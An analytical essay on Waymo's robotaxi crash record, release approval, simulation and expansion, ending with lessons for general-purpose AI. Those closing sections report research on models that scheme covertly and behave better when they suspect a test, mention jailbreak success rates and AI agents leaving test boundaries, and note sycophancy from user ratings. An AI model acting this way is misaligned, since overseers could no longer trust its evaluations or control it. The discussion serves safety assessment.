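The published crash record covers Waymo's service up to June 2026, with the software, streets and support staff of the time. Anyone who approves the next release, or the first driverless trip in a new city, has to judge its safety before it has a crash record. The existing record is weaker evidence for that judgment when more has changed, and the rest of the evidence has to come from what Waymo learns beforehand.

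### One average over many versions

Waymo's cars drove the 271.3 million miles on many releases of the software. Pooling the releases makes the estimate more precise because it includes more crashes, but the pooled rate is an average over systems that behaved differently. If a new release had doubled the rate of injury crashes over the last 20 million miles, from 0.67 to 1.34 per million, the pooled rate would have risen only to about 0.72, and the reduction relative to human drivers would have fallen from 82 to 81 percent.

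Jackson and colleagues, like Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, think that a change to the code invalidates the evidence from earlier miles. This view is more reasonable for a retrained network than for a small code fix, because engineers cannot always tell which behaviours retraining has changed. Zhao and colleagues extended their cautious Bayesian method to new software versions and new environments, using what the assessor already knows about how the new failure rate relates to the old one. If nobody can justify a belief about that relationship, the old record provides little evidence about the new failure rate.

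Waymo replies that recent miles dominate the total because the fleet has grown so fast, and that smaller parts of the record would contain too few crashes to support firm conclusions. It adds that researchers have long pooled data on different manufacturers' versions of older technologies, such as automatic emergency braking. Waymo says the safety of a new release is a separate and equally important question, which it answers through its release process.

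The point about recent miles is correct, since Waymo drove about 100 million of its 271.3 million miles after December 2025. The comparison with emergency braking is weaker. A pooled study estimates a technology's average effect for the public, and a buyer can't tell from it whether one maker's system works.

The record is now large enough to compare earlier miles with later ones. Waymo reported 82 percent fewer injury crashes at about 170 million miles and 82 percent again at 271.3 million, so the reduction over the miles in between must have been about the same. For airbag crashes, subtracting the earlier totals from the later ones gives a reduction of about 79 percent over the later miles, compared with 83 percent before, a difference well within what chance could produce. These estimates are rough because Waymo rounds its percentages and the mix of cities changed. Still, the average reduction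 has stayed about the same through many software updates.

One figure on Waymo's page is poor evidence that the software improved, although it seems to show a large improvement. In an example about statistics, Waymo uses 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, a reduction of only 71 percent. The example probably used a different count from Waymo's other totals. If the counts were the same, there would have been only about a dozen airbag crashes in the next 100 million miles and more than 30 in the 100 million after that.

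How quickly a bad software release would be detected depends on which kind of crash it made more common. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo's cars have about 11 injury crashes in four weeks. If a release doubled that rate, there would be about 21, and a simple Poisson test would detect the change about 85 percent of the time. The same test would need more than four years to detect a doubling in serious-injury crashes. But if a release were only as safe as human drivers, the fleet would have a serious-injury crash roughly every eight days, and the problem would probably be clear within a month.

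Outsiders can't run these tests on each software release, because about 99 percent of Waymo's crashes between June 2025 and April 2026 have the same software label in the federal reports that Jang used. The label doesn't distinguish the release with the school-bus fault from the one that corrected it, both of which fall in that period.

Waymo could make a much cleaner comparison between software versions itself. It already installs new software in phases, so some cars run the old version for a while as others run the new one. If it chose at random which cars in each city went first, both groups would face the same streets and weather. With half the fleet on each version, about three months would usually be enough to detect a doubling of injury crashes. Waymo may not want to hold back a release for that long, but near misses are more common than crashes, so comparing them would take less time.

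### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo's *A Blueprint for AV Safety* (2023) made "absence of unreasonable risk" the top-level goal of the company's safety case. This means that the risk left after Waymo has dealt with the hazards it knows about is low enough to accept. The hazards fall into three groups: the vehicle, including its sensors and computers; its driving behaviour; and the running of the service, including maintenance and remote assistance.

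*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) reports that a United Nations regulation and a European Union one both adopt the same standard and use human driving as the baseline. Only the EU regulation ties its criteria to the system's operating envelope. The review finds it unclear how either would deal with anything beyond net accident statistics. An ambulance stuck behind a stalled robotaxi is one example.

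Waymo published its release criteria in 2025. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list twelve, of which these six bear most directly on the road record:

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
| --- | --- |
| Collision avoidance | Performance in conflicts that other road users start, against a model of an attentive driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles at each severity, against an adjusted human benchmark and earlier releases |
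| Impeded progress | Rates of improper stops, slowing and stranded cars, against targets |
| Road rules | Violations per mile or successes per encounter, against targets |
| High severity | Coverage of foreseeable dangerous scenarios, and how often new ones turn up |
| Field safety | Monitoring after release, with the power to suspend all or part of the service |

The other six cover system hazards, cybersecurity, engineering requirements, pedestrians and cyclists, software bugs and the tracking of unresolved risks. The specialist responsible for each method reports to a committee of senior leaders. The committee makes a recommendation, and Waymo's Safety Board decides. It combines the twelve results by judgement, because Favarò and colleagues think nobody can yet add up risks from such different sources.

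The board also decides how to release the software. It can install it in stages, cap the fleet's total mileage, divide the miles among cities according to how well Waymo knows them, and keep new conditions such as denser fog out of the operating envelope. A mileage cap limits the total harm a hidden fault can do before somebody notices it, but it doesn't reduce the risk on any single trip.

According to *Safe to Deploy* (2025), Waymo does the same analysis before every safety-relevant software update, new area and new vehicle, so this analysis is the main source of assurance about things the fleet hasn't yet done. Outsiders can see that the criteria are sensible, but not how demanding they are, because Favarò and colleagues leave out the numerical targets. They want industry and regulators to agree on measures first. The people who write the safety case are independent of those who run the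 tests, and another reviewer checks for bias, but they all work inside the company. California does review expansions of the envelope, and in *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) Waymo asked the state to approve an updated passenger safety plan for one.

The approval process has had mixed results. Waymo's injury rate has stayed low through many approvals. But three months after publishing the criteria, Waymo issued the release that made its cars drive past stopped school buses, an error the criteria on road rules seem designed to catch. The process seems better at keeping the overall injury rate low than at catching a new error in how the cars follow a particular rule.

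### Replaying fatal crashes and modelling an attentive driver

Deaths are too rare for Waymo to compare directly, so it relies partly on the simulated Chandler crashes. In those simulations, its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver.

The 100 percent figure is less impressive because Waymo lists speeding, impairment and distraction among the top causes of fatal collisions, and software that keeps to the speed limit and can't be drunk or distracted removes those causes before an emergency develops. The 82 percent figure comes from a harder test, in which somebody else has already made the mistake. The software still failed to avoid nearly a fifth of those crashes, though it may have made some of them less severe. A set of crashes caused by human drivers is also unlikely to include anything like the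 one in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian.

In its other comparison, Waymo tests the software against its model of an attentive, unimpaired driver. Engineers run both through the same conflicts and score which one avoids more collisions or causes milder injuries. They grade each group of scenarios as a whole, so the software can pass a group even if it does worse than the model in some of them.

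This is a higher standard than the average driver, and it partly answers the complaint that Waymo's crash benchmark includes drunk and distracted people. But the test covers only conflicts that other road users start, and it measures little of the caution a driver takes beforehand. For the Santa Monica collision, for example, Waymo's model driver approached the school at the same speed as the car. A more demanding model would choose its own speed based on the warning signs in the street before the child ran out.

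### Situations nobody thought to simulate

*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes how assessors can turn simulated tests into an estimate of overall risk:

*risk = sum over all scenarios in the envelope of (how often the scenario occurs × chance of a crash × harm if there is one)*

The injury rate from real roads is a similar sum, but it includes injuries in unforeseen situations. A simulated assessment in effect assigns zero risk to any scenario missing from its catalogue.

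Simulation can still produce situations that no engineer imagined. A program that places people, vehicles and objects at random might well produce two movers, a tall mirror and a girl with a bicycle. The test would be useful only if the simulated lidar beams bounced off the glass as real ones do. If the simulator modeled the mirror as an ordinary solid panel, the car would pass the test, and the engineers would be more confident than they should be. Simulators can therefore produce new combinations of things they already represent well, but they are poor at revealing effects that their makers left out.

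To gauge how many dangerous scenarios remain unfound, Waymo's criterion on high-severity scenarios has assessors consider how quickly new ones are still turning up, which is the same idea as the Good–Turing estimate. A falling rate does not necessarily mean that few remain, because a simulator may have started to repeat the same scenarios. The number of new dangerous scenarios found per million road miles would avoid that problem, and Waymo has the data to publish it.

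Waymo's recent recalls involved school buses and road cones, which are familiar hazards, so testing a wider range of scenarios would not have been enough to prevent the failures. Engineers also have to specify what the car should do in each scenario. A simulated car that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone will pass a collision test, and will fail only if someone has also written a test that checks whether it stops for the bus.

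### Two newer cities

Expansion is a natural test of whether the record carries over. Austin and Atlanta came later than the other three areas in Waymo's comparison, and CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes Waymo as including Atlanta for the first time in data to March 2026. Adding up Waymo's figures for each group gives:

| | Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles | Austin, Atlanta |
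| --- | --- | --- |
| Rider-only miles (millions) | 241.6 | 29.7 |
| Injury crashes per million miles | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Airbag crashes per million miles | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Serious-injury crashes | 3 | 0 (human drivers: about 5.5) |

Waymo's cars were no worse in the newer cities. The injury rate there is based on about 18 crashes, so the true rate could be from 0.36 to 0.96, which rules out a rate much more than 40 percent above that in the older cities. The cars also had no serious-injury crashes where human drivers would have had 5.5, a result with less than a 1 percent chance of happening at the human rate.

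Early results from a single city are much less reliable. In the IIHS data to the end of 2024, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4 percent above the human rate, based on two crashes. Eighteen months and 20 million miles later, Waymo reports 84 percent fewer injury crashes there than human drivers. The two measures differ, but most of the change surely comes from having more data.

This is the best public evidence that the driving carries over to new places. But it has a selection problem, because Waymo chose both cities, decided when they were ready, and shows rates only for areas with enough miles. The comparison doesn't include Dallas or Houston, where anybody could hail a car by August 2026, or Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, where Waymo was preparing driverless operations in July. London and Singapore, both on Waymo's list, will be a bigger step because people there drive on the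 left.

Waymo can find out quickly whether it has fewer injury crashes than human drivers in a new city. If human drivers there have three per million miles, a first million miles without one would show with 95 percent confidence that Waymo does better. At its usual rate, Waymo has about an even chance of driving that far without an injury crash. The same test for serious injuries requires about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash, which would take 100 cars nearly three years at 140 miles a day each.

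### An insurer's forecast for Miami

Insurers have to set a price before a fleet has driven its first local mile. Jang's pricing paper, a single-author preprint from June 2026, is an attempt to calculate what Waymo's record implies for such a city. Jang used the same 648 crashes and estimated 116 million miles as for the credibility weights to fit a model that, in simplified form, multiplies four things:

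*crash rate = overall rate × effect of local conditions × effect of the city × effect of the software version*

In a city with no record, the city effect is unknown, so the model borrows it from cities with similar streets. A neural network judged similarity from road maps, census data and past fatal crashes. Its forecasts, for reportable crashes of any severity, were:

| City | Most similar city | Median forecast, per million miles | 95 percent range |
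| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Miami | San Francisco | 0.68 | 0.045 to 11.3 |
| Boston | San Francisco | 1.18 | 0.14 to 8.3 |
| Denver | Austin | 0.98 | 0.20 to 3.9 |

The top of Miami's range is 250 times the bottom, so an insurer could hardly set a price from it. But the estimate changes quickly with local data. Miami's median falls to 0.30 if the first million local miles bring no crashes, and rises to 2.1 if they bring three.

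The medians themselves look too low, since all three are far below 2.9, the lowest rate Jang observed in any city (Phoenix). A likely reason is that the formula for new cities leaves out the software version. In Jang's model, the version involved in nearly all the crashes multiplies the rate by about six. Including that factor would raise the medians to roughly 4 for Miami, 7 for Boston and 6 for Denver, much closer to the observed rates.

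Jang's mileage estimates are also weak. Waymo doesn't publish miles for the study period, so Jang interpolated between company milestones and split the total by each city's share of all miles up to December 2025. That gives Phoenix 40 percent, because its service is the oldest. Going by Waymo's later totals, Phoenix had only about 26 percent of the four cities' miles in the first half of 2026, while Austin's share had nearly doubled to 11 percent.

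The correction matters a good deal:

| City | Crashes | Rate with Jang's mileage | Rate with shares from early 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| San Francisco | 254 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 7.2 | 5.0 |
| Austin | 74 | 10.2 | 5.7 |

The true rates probably lie between the two columns, because Jang's period began in June 2025. Either way, the cities differ less than they first appear to, which makes it more reasonable to carry the record over to new ones. Jang's credibility weights of 0.12 to 0.46 would probably also be lower, so an insurer should rely even more on Waymo's overall average.

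Jang tested the model by leaving out each city in turn and predicting it from the other three. Treating all cities as identical did badly, but mostly because of Phoenix, whose mileage is doubtful. Using the similarity scores did no better than treating the cities as unrelated. Jang calculates that it would take about twelve cities to tell whether the scores help. Waymo already serves more than that, including Miami and Denver, so it could settle the question by publishing monthly miles for each city.

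### Freeways and snow

The freeway record is short and interrupted. Waymo opened freeways to riders in November 2025, stopped in May 2026 and resumed on July 29, as Holt reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). Because of California's ban on November 11 and Waymo's withdrawal elsewhere, riders have had at most about ten months of freeway service, too little for a separate comparison of crash rates.

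Crash reports had not revealed the problem with construction zones. At the time of the spring recall, federal data contained only four incidents involving Waymo cars on or near Phoenix freeways, none of them in a construction zone, according to *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix*.

Before bringing the service back in July, Waymo upgraded the software and ran simulations and further tests. The return was gradual, starting in Phoenix. By November, Waymo's cars had entered closed lanes at least 11 more times. Neither the good record on surface streets nor success in whatever tests the new software had passed carried over to this hazard.

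Driverless fleets have almost no safety record in snow. Waymo says its crash comparison includes no appreciable snowfall, either for its own cars or for human drivers. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (October 2025) claimed success in rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, and described snowier weather as the next capability to validate.

Waymo spent the following winter testing and filmed its cars on slushy streets in six places. *Waymo is tweaking its self-driving car tech to navigate in heavy snowfall* (Hunt, 2026) describes what the company was still working on, including battery charging in the cold, each city's road closures, and where to let riders out beside a snowbank. The cars in Philadelphia still had a driver aboard. CBS News' *Waymo enters second phase of testing in Denver* called Denver the company's only test city with regular snow and ice, but the winter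 there was warm and dry.

In *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout*, Fish reports Waymo's claim that the lack of snow hardly mattered, because "what one vehicle learns benefits the entire fleet". This is partly right, since cars that drove in lake-effect snow in the Midwest can supply training data for Denver. But data from supervised cars is evidence of safe driverless operation only if outsiders know how often the human had to take over, and Waymo has not published that figure for snow.

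Denver's driverless service opened in the summer of 2026. Detroit's driverless tests began in early October, according to *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit* (Kast and Grainer, 2026). On November 10, WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026) still treated the question in its title as unanswered.

Waymo's move to Detroit changes the equipment as well as the weather and streets. The company is using a new vehicle there, the Ojai, with the sixth generation of its driving system, which has new cameras, radar and lidar, according to *Waymo begins fully autonomous testing in Detroit, other northern cities*. Nearly all the crashes in Jang's data involved the fifth generation. If the Ojai crashes more often in Detroit in January than older cars do in Phoenix, nobody will be able to tell whether the weather, the streets or the equipment is the cause. Waymo could separate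 these by also running Ojais in Phoenix and reporting their crash rate there.

### How much of the gain comes from the envelope

Easier roads alone can't explain the 82 percent reduction, but the envelope may still contribute to it. The envelope's effect is the difference between how often Waymo's cars crash with their limits and how often they would crash without them. Nobody has measured the crash rate without limits, because no driverless fleet runs outside an envelope.

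Even rare exposure to excluded conditions could matter a great deal. As a hypothetical example, if Waymo's cars had no limits, they might drive 2 percent of their miles on ice and in other excluded conditions, and have 20 injury crashes per million miles there. Their overall rate would then rise from 0.67 to about 1.06, and the reduction against today's benchmark would shrink from 82 to 72 percent. Human drivers also crash more on ice, though, so a fair benchmark would rise too. In this example, the envelope would prevent more than a third of the injury crashes the fleet would otherwise have, but most of the gap to human drivers would still come from how the cars drive.

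The existing evidence is only suggestive. Cruise's record in San Francisco showed that an operating envelope is not enough by itself. Waymo removed its restrictions on thick fog and heavy rain after October 2023. Its injury rate was 0.6 per million miles before and is 0.67 now, but the earlier rate came from four crashes, and too much else changed to isolate the effect of removing the restrictions. Freeways are the clearest case, since cars that stay off them can't enter closed freeway lanes. However, those cars drive on surface streets instead, and nobody has published how the total risk compares.

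A randomised expansion would be much more informative. When Waymo is ready to allow driving in heavier rain or on a new class of road, it could draw lots to decide which cities or depots get the change first, then compare them with those still waiting. Medical researchers use this design when everyone will eventually receive a treatment but not all at once. Waymo already staggers its rollouts, so drawing lots would take little extra effort.

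In conditions too dangerous to try without a driver, cars with trained specialists at the wheel could go beyond the limits. Each time a specialist took over, engineers would simulate what the software would have done next. If the rate of simulated crashes was higher in snow than on dry roads in the same city, the difference would give an estimate of the crashes the snow restriction prevents. The estimate would depend on the simulator, but the situations simulated would come from real takeovers.

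Miles driven near a limit also help show how much that limit contributes to safety. If Waymo suspends driverless trips above a certain intensity of rain, it can plot near misses per mile against rain intensity up to that level. A steep rise near the limit would mean that the limit is probably preventing crashes. A flat line would suggest that the cars could handle somewhat heavier rain and that the limit has so far contributed little to the safety record.

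Waymo's choice of routes needs a different test, because the company makes that choice within the permitted area. Waymo could send a small random share of trips, with a specialist on board, through awkward junctions it would otherwise choose to avoid, and count the conflicts on both kinds of route. It would be simpler for Waymo to publish its mileage by street. Researchers could then compare its cars with human drivers on the same streets and see how much of the 82 percent remains.

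## What the record implies for general-purpose AI

Researchers on both sides of the debate about general-purpose AI treat driverless cars as a precedent for these models, such as ChatGPT, which people use for many unrelated tasks. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, argues in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that the AI in vehicles works on the same principles as large language models. On the Center for Auto Safety's *Artificial Intelligence and Auto Safety with Phil Koopman*, Koopman says he thinks the lessons of robotaxis apply to anything that contains AI.

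Both mean this mainly as a warning. Cummings's slide set *Deploying AI* lists five lessons, including that failures can be surprising, that maintaining an AI system matters as much as creating it, and that designers should consider the wider system around it. Waymo's record supports these three. Its school-bus fault came with a software update, and the San Francisco power cut overloaded its support staff.

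Futurism's *Wreck Less* reports that The Atlantic contrasted Waymo's safety with the harm chatbots have done to some users. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith told The Atlantic that "if Waymo worked as well as ChatGPT, they'd be dead". Chatbot companies could release a product that was often wrong because most wrong answers do little damage, but Waymo had to be far more reliable before it could remove the driver.

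### The hopeful argument

Nobody can inspect a large neural network and predict everything it will do. Waymo had this problem, yet its cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. It started in a small area with people at the wheel, then removed them and added streets, cities and weather as evidence accumulated. When faults appeared, its engineers corrected them, though not always at the first attempt. If that procedure can make one opaque system safer than people, developers of other opaque systems could follow it. They would limit how the system is used, expand its use in stages, compare the harm it causes with the harm people cause, and keep correcting faults, without first having to explain how the network works.

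*AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025), a survey of research and regulation, similarly favours assurance based on data about how a system behaves. It calls this approach transferable because safety engineers don't need to study the AI's architecture. A Semafor columnist argues instead that general-purpose models will need new breakthroughs to become predictable, and perhaps an understanding of why they do what they do. Waymo's record is good evidence that a low average rate of harm doesn't require such an understanding.

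Waymo pairs its trained network with a separate checking layer that enforces physical limits and traffic laws. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this layer "non-negotiable". The part of the car closest to a chatbot, a model that Waymo trained with Gemini, only supplies hints about unusual scenes, because Waymo found such models too slow for real-time control and weak at judging space. This design suggests that such a model may be useful in a dangerous job if other software makes the final decision. That conclusion is less absolute than that of Cummings, whom *Assured autonomy* (2025) quotes as saying that generative AI is "simply too dangerous to include in safety-critical systems".

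A similar disagreement has arisen over safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that these cases mostly argue that a model is safe to release because its developer found no dangerous behaviour in testing. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers reduced its risks throughout development, not just because it didn't crash in tests. They accept that testing is necessary, but want the safety case to start before training and continue until the developer retires the system. Waymo's history fits this approach better than "release and correct", since according to Axios the company spent more than 15 years building its lead.

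### Six conditions that helped Waymo

Waymo's procedure also depended on features of driving that other tasks may lack. The table gives a rough judgement for three kinds of product: a chatbot that only produces text, a coding agent that edits files and runs commands, and an agent with wide access to someone's email, accounts and payments.

| Condition | Robotaxi | Chatbot | Coding agent | Agent with wide access |
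| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Countable outcomes | Mostly | Poorly | Partly | Poorly |
| Human baseline | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Poorly |
| Limited harm per failure | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Poorly |
| Tolerable way to stop | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | Partly |
| Quick feedback | Mostly | Partly | Mostly | Poorly |
| Conditions that can be fenced off | Mostly | Poorly | Partly | Poorly |

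Crashes are physical events that can be counted, and miles are a natural measure of exposure. Abraham and colleagues could use official mileage for driverless cars, but had nothing comparable for deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images). They estimated deepfake use from the number of people who had bookmarked eight software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, assuming that each bookmark lost half its value in 24 months. This measures the popularity of the tools rather than the number of fakes people make.

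A chatbot's developer can count conversations, but the harm from bad advice is harder to count because it happens later and elsewhere. Coding agents are easier to measure because failed tests and outages are easy to count, although a security hole can stay hidden for years. An agent with wide access has no obvious unit to count, because an error rate per task gives a calendar entry the same weight as a bank transfer. Even for robotaxis, the count is incomplete. Koopman's *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning* lists blocked fire trucks and night-time honking in parking lots among the burdens that a lower crash rate doesn't address.

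Driving is an easy case for setting a human baseline, because people and robotaxis do the same job on the same streets, but estimates of the human injury crash rate in San Francisco still differ about fivefold. Researchers could compare a coding agent's defects with those of programmers working on the same software, or a chatbot's medical answers with a doctor's. But many chatbot users would otherwise have asked a search engine, a friend or nobody. An agent that handles thousands of accounts at once has no close human equivalent.

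Koopman doubts that averages will settle the matter even for cars. He expects the public to compare robotaxis with people one incident at a time, and he considers Waymo's claims overstated and irrelevant to other companies. The IIHS study answers the charge of overstatement well, at least for crashes in general, but he is right about other companies, as Cruise showed.

**Limited harm per failure.** One car can injure only the people near it, which is why Waymo's injury total says a good deal about the harm from past surprises. Totals are much less informative when a single failure can be enormous. Suppose an AI system has two kinds of failure:

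- One happens once in 10,000 tasks and harms one person.
- The other happens once in a billion tasks and harms 10 million people.

The large, rare failure causes 100 times as much expected harm per task as the small, common one. Yet a record of 100 million tasks would contain about 10,000 of the small failures and, with 90 percent probability, none of the large ones. *Assured autonomy* warns of this pattern, in which rare conditions that affect many decisions at once account for most of the social cost.

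Most chatbot errors affect one user, but help with a biological weapon could affect millions. A coding agent's mistake has little effect in a private project but can spread widely through software that other programs depend on. An agent with wide access can do harm through every account it can reach. Feakins and colleagues note that the usual formula, probability times severity, doesn't work for an existential catastrophe because the severity appears infinite. British safety law instead requires companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", but somebody must still judge when further precautions would cost too much.

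**A tolerable way to stop.** Chatbots meet this condition about as well as cars do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that in high-stakes work an AI system ask for clarification or decline to answer, because either is better than a confident error. Declining usually does the user little harm, though it could do a lot if the user is in a mental health crisis. A coding agent can usually stop and restore the previous version of its files, unless it has already changed a live database. Stopping helps less when an agent has wide access, because it cannot unsend an email, and making only half of a series of payments may be worse than making all or none. In every case the system also has to recognise that it should stop.

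**Quick feedback.** Waymo uses an AI model called the Critic to search millions of road miles a week for bad driving, so it can find many faults that never cause a crash. Coding agents get feedback even faster, since automated tests can run in seconds. Chatbot users also respond at once, but they give high ratings to what pleases them. Feakins and colleagues mention that training on these ratings can make a model more sycophantic, so quick feedback can reinforce a fault. The effects of an agent with wide access may appear weeks later, at an organisation that doesn't know an AI was involved. Public reporting is slow even for driverless cars, with an average delay of 170 days in the press-based database that Abraham and colleagues used.

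Waymo can restrict the conditions its cars operate in by keeping every car inside a mapped area, but a chatbot accepts any sentence its users type. Some users look for prompts that get past its limits, known as jailbreaks. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) notes that jailbreaks succeed tens of percent of the time in some evaluations, whereas safety engineers may aim for one unsafe failure in a million operations. It adds that nobody can say whether the jailbreak rate is acceptable without knowing what the model is for. Some developers also let users download and retrain their models, after which the developers can no longer enforce any limits on how the models are used.

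*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) classes command-line coding agents such as Claude Code as general-purpose because they can edit files, run commands and reach the internet. An owner can remove some of those powers, but for an agent with wide access this would take away most of its value. Robots that do many kinds of physical work will present the same difficulty. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) predicts that no training will cover every situation they meet and no set of defences will stop every determined attacker.

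### When a model can recognise a test

Waymo's cars drive the same way whether or not someone is collecting statistics. A flooded road or a hidden police officer is just as hard to handle in a test as on an ordinary trip. Volkswagen's diesel cars did behave differently in emissions tests, but engineers had programmed them to. A capable general-purpose model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

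OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research found evidence of this in 2025. They trained models to reason about written rules against scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Feakins and colleagues report that the training reduced the measured rate from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. But OpenAI and Apollo also found that the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and that they acted covertly less often when they believed they were. OpenAI and Apollo therefore could not rule out that test awareness explained part of the improvement.

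A hypothetical model shows how large the error could be. Suppose it misbehaves in 10 percent of tasks that it takes to be real and in 0.1 percent of those it suspects are tests. If it suspects 95 percent of tests, its measured rate is:

*0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10% ≈ 0.6%*

If the system rarely suspected a test in real use, the rate would be close to 10 percent, about 17 times the 0.6 percent found in testing. Running ten times as many tests would make the 0.6 percent figure more precise but no closer to the rate in real use. Having too few miles is a different problem, because more driving eventually solves it.

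If a user approves each command a coding agent proposes, the resulting record describes the agent and the user together, as it does for a Level 2 car and its driver. Waymo calls gradual improvement of a driver-assistance system a "false summit" on the way to full autonomy, and says that driving without a person reveals situations that supervision can hide. Supervising an agent can probably hide such situations too.

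Developers can avoid part of the problem by measuring behaviour in actual use, which is where Waymo's crash record comes from. They could check a random sample of real tasks or build tests that closely copy them. This works for failures that are common and mild, but not for finding out whether a model would help with a biological weapon, because the first real case could be a disaster. Developers also cannot assume that a test will contain the system, since AI agents left the intended boundaries of their tests in 2026.

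### Narrow products with real envelopes

A company can still build a narrow product on a general-purpose model and give that product an operating envelope. Khlaaf (2023) proposed this in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*. She argued that the lack of an envelope makes the risks of general-purpose models "intractable" to evaluate, because the models have so many possible uses. She noted that aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle. McDermid and colleagues likewise found that analysing every way a manufacturer might install an electric motor in a car was harder than analysing one actual design.

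Khlaaf wants a separate assessment for each application. It would cover the task, the people involved, the routes by which harm could occur, the groups it might affect unequally, and the assets at risk. The robotaxi record suggests adding a way to stop, a measure of exposure and a rule for updates. For an invented agent that handles refunds for an online shop, the specification might be:

| What to specify | Refund agent |
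| --- | --- |
| Task | Requests about goods bought in the past 90 days |
| People | Customers writing in English or Spanish, and the staff who take over |
| Data and tools | Can read orders and issue refunds; no email or web access |
| Hard limits | $100 per refund and $20,000 a day, enforced by ordinary code |
| Cases to hand over | Injuries, threats, suspected fraud, anything unclear |
| Way to stop | A queue, with enough staff for a day when the agent is switched off |
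| Exposure and baseline | Wrong decisions per 1,000 requests, compared with staff and broken down by language |
| Updates | New model versions start with 1 percent of requests |

This product would meet all six conditions fairly well, and in one respect its envelope would be stronger than a robotaxi's. A map limits where a car drives, but not how badly it drives there. The refund agent can't pay out more than $20,000 a day even if every decision is wrong, because the limit doesn't depend on the model. Surprises would still occur within the envelope, since customers can write anything, and *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) accepts that nobody can list every situation even for a car. The shop can afford the resulting losses because of the daily limit.

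A limit such as "anything unclear" can't be written as a number in a few lines of code, because somebody has to define "unclear." *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) presents a mathematical method for deriving an envelope from data, intended for aviation, among other uses. Such an envelope could help identify requests unlike any the shop has seen. It would help less with a request that only looks ordinary, such as one with a forged receipt.

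A coding agent can have a real operating envelope too, if its owner confines it to one project, withholds passwords for live systems and has a person review each change. These limits take away some of the speed that made the agent attractive, and the owner will be tempted to loosen them after a few good months. Waymo also widened its limits as its record improved, but in California it needed the regulator's approval, while most companies that use a coding agent can loosen its limits without anyone's approval.

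Separate envelopes also give little protection against a fault that many products share. Thousands of narrow products may depend on the same model, so one bad update could affect them all on the same day. McDermid and colleagues ask what would happen if the booking systems for every form of transport failed in the same way at once. They suggest that existing regulators assess each product in its own field, while national AI regulators watch for risks that span fields.
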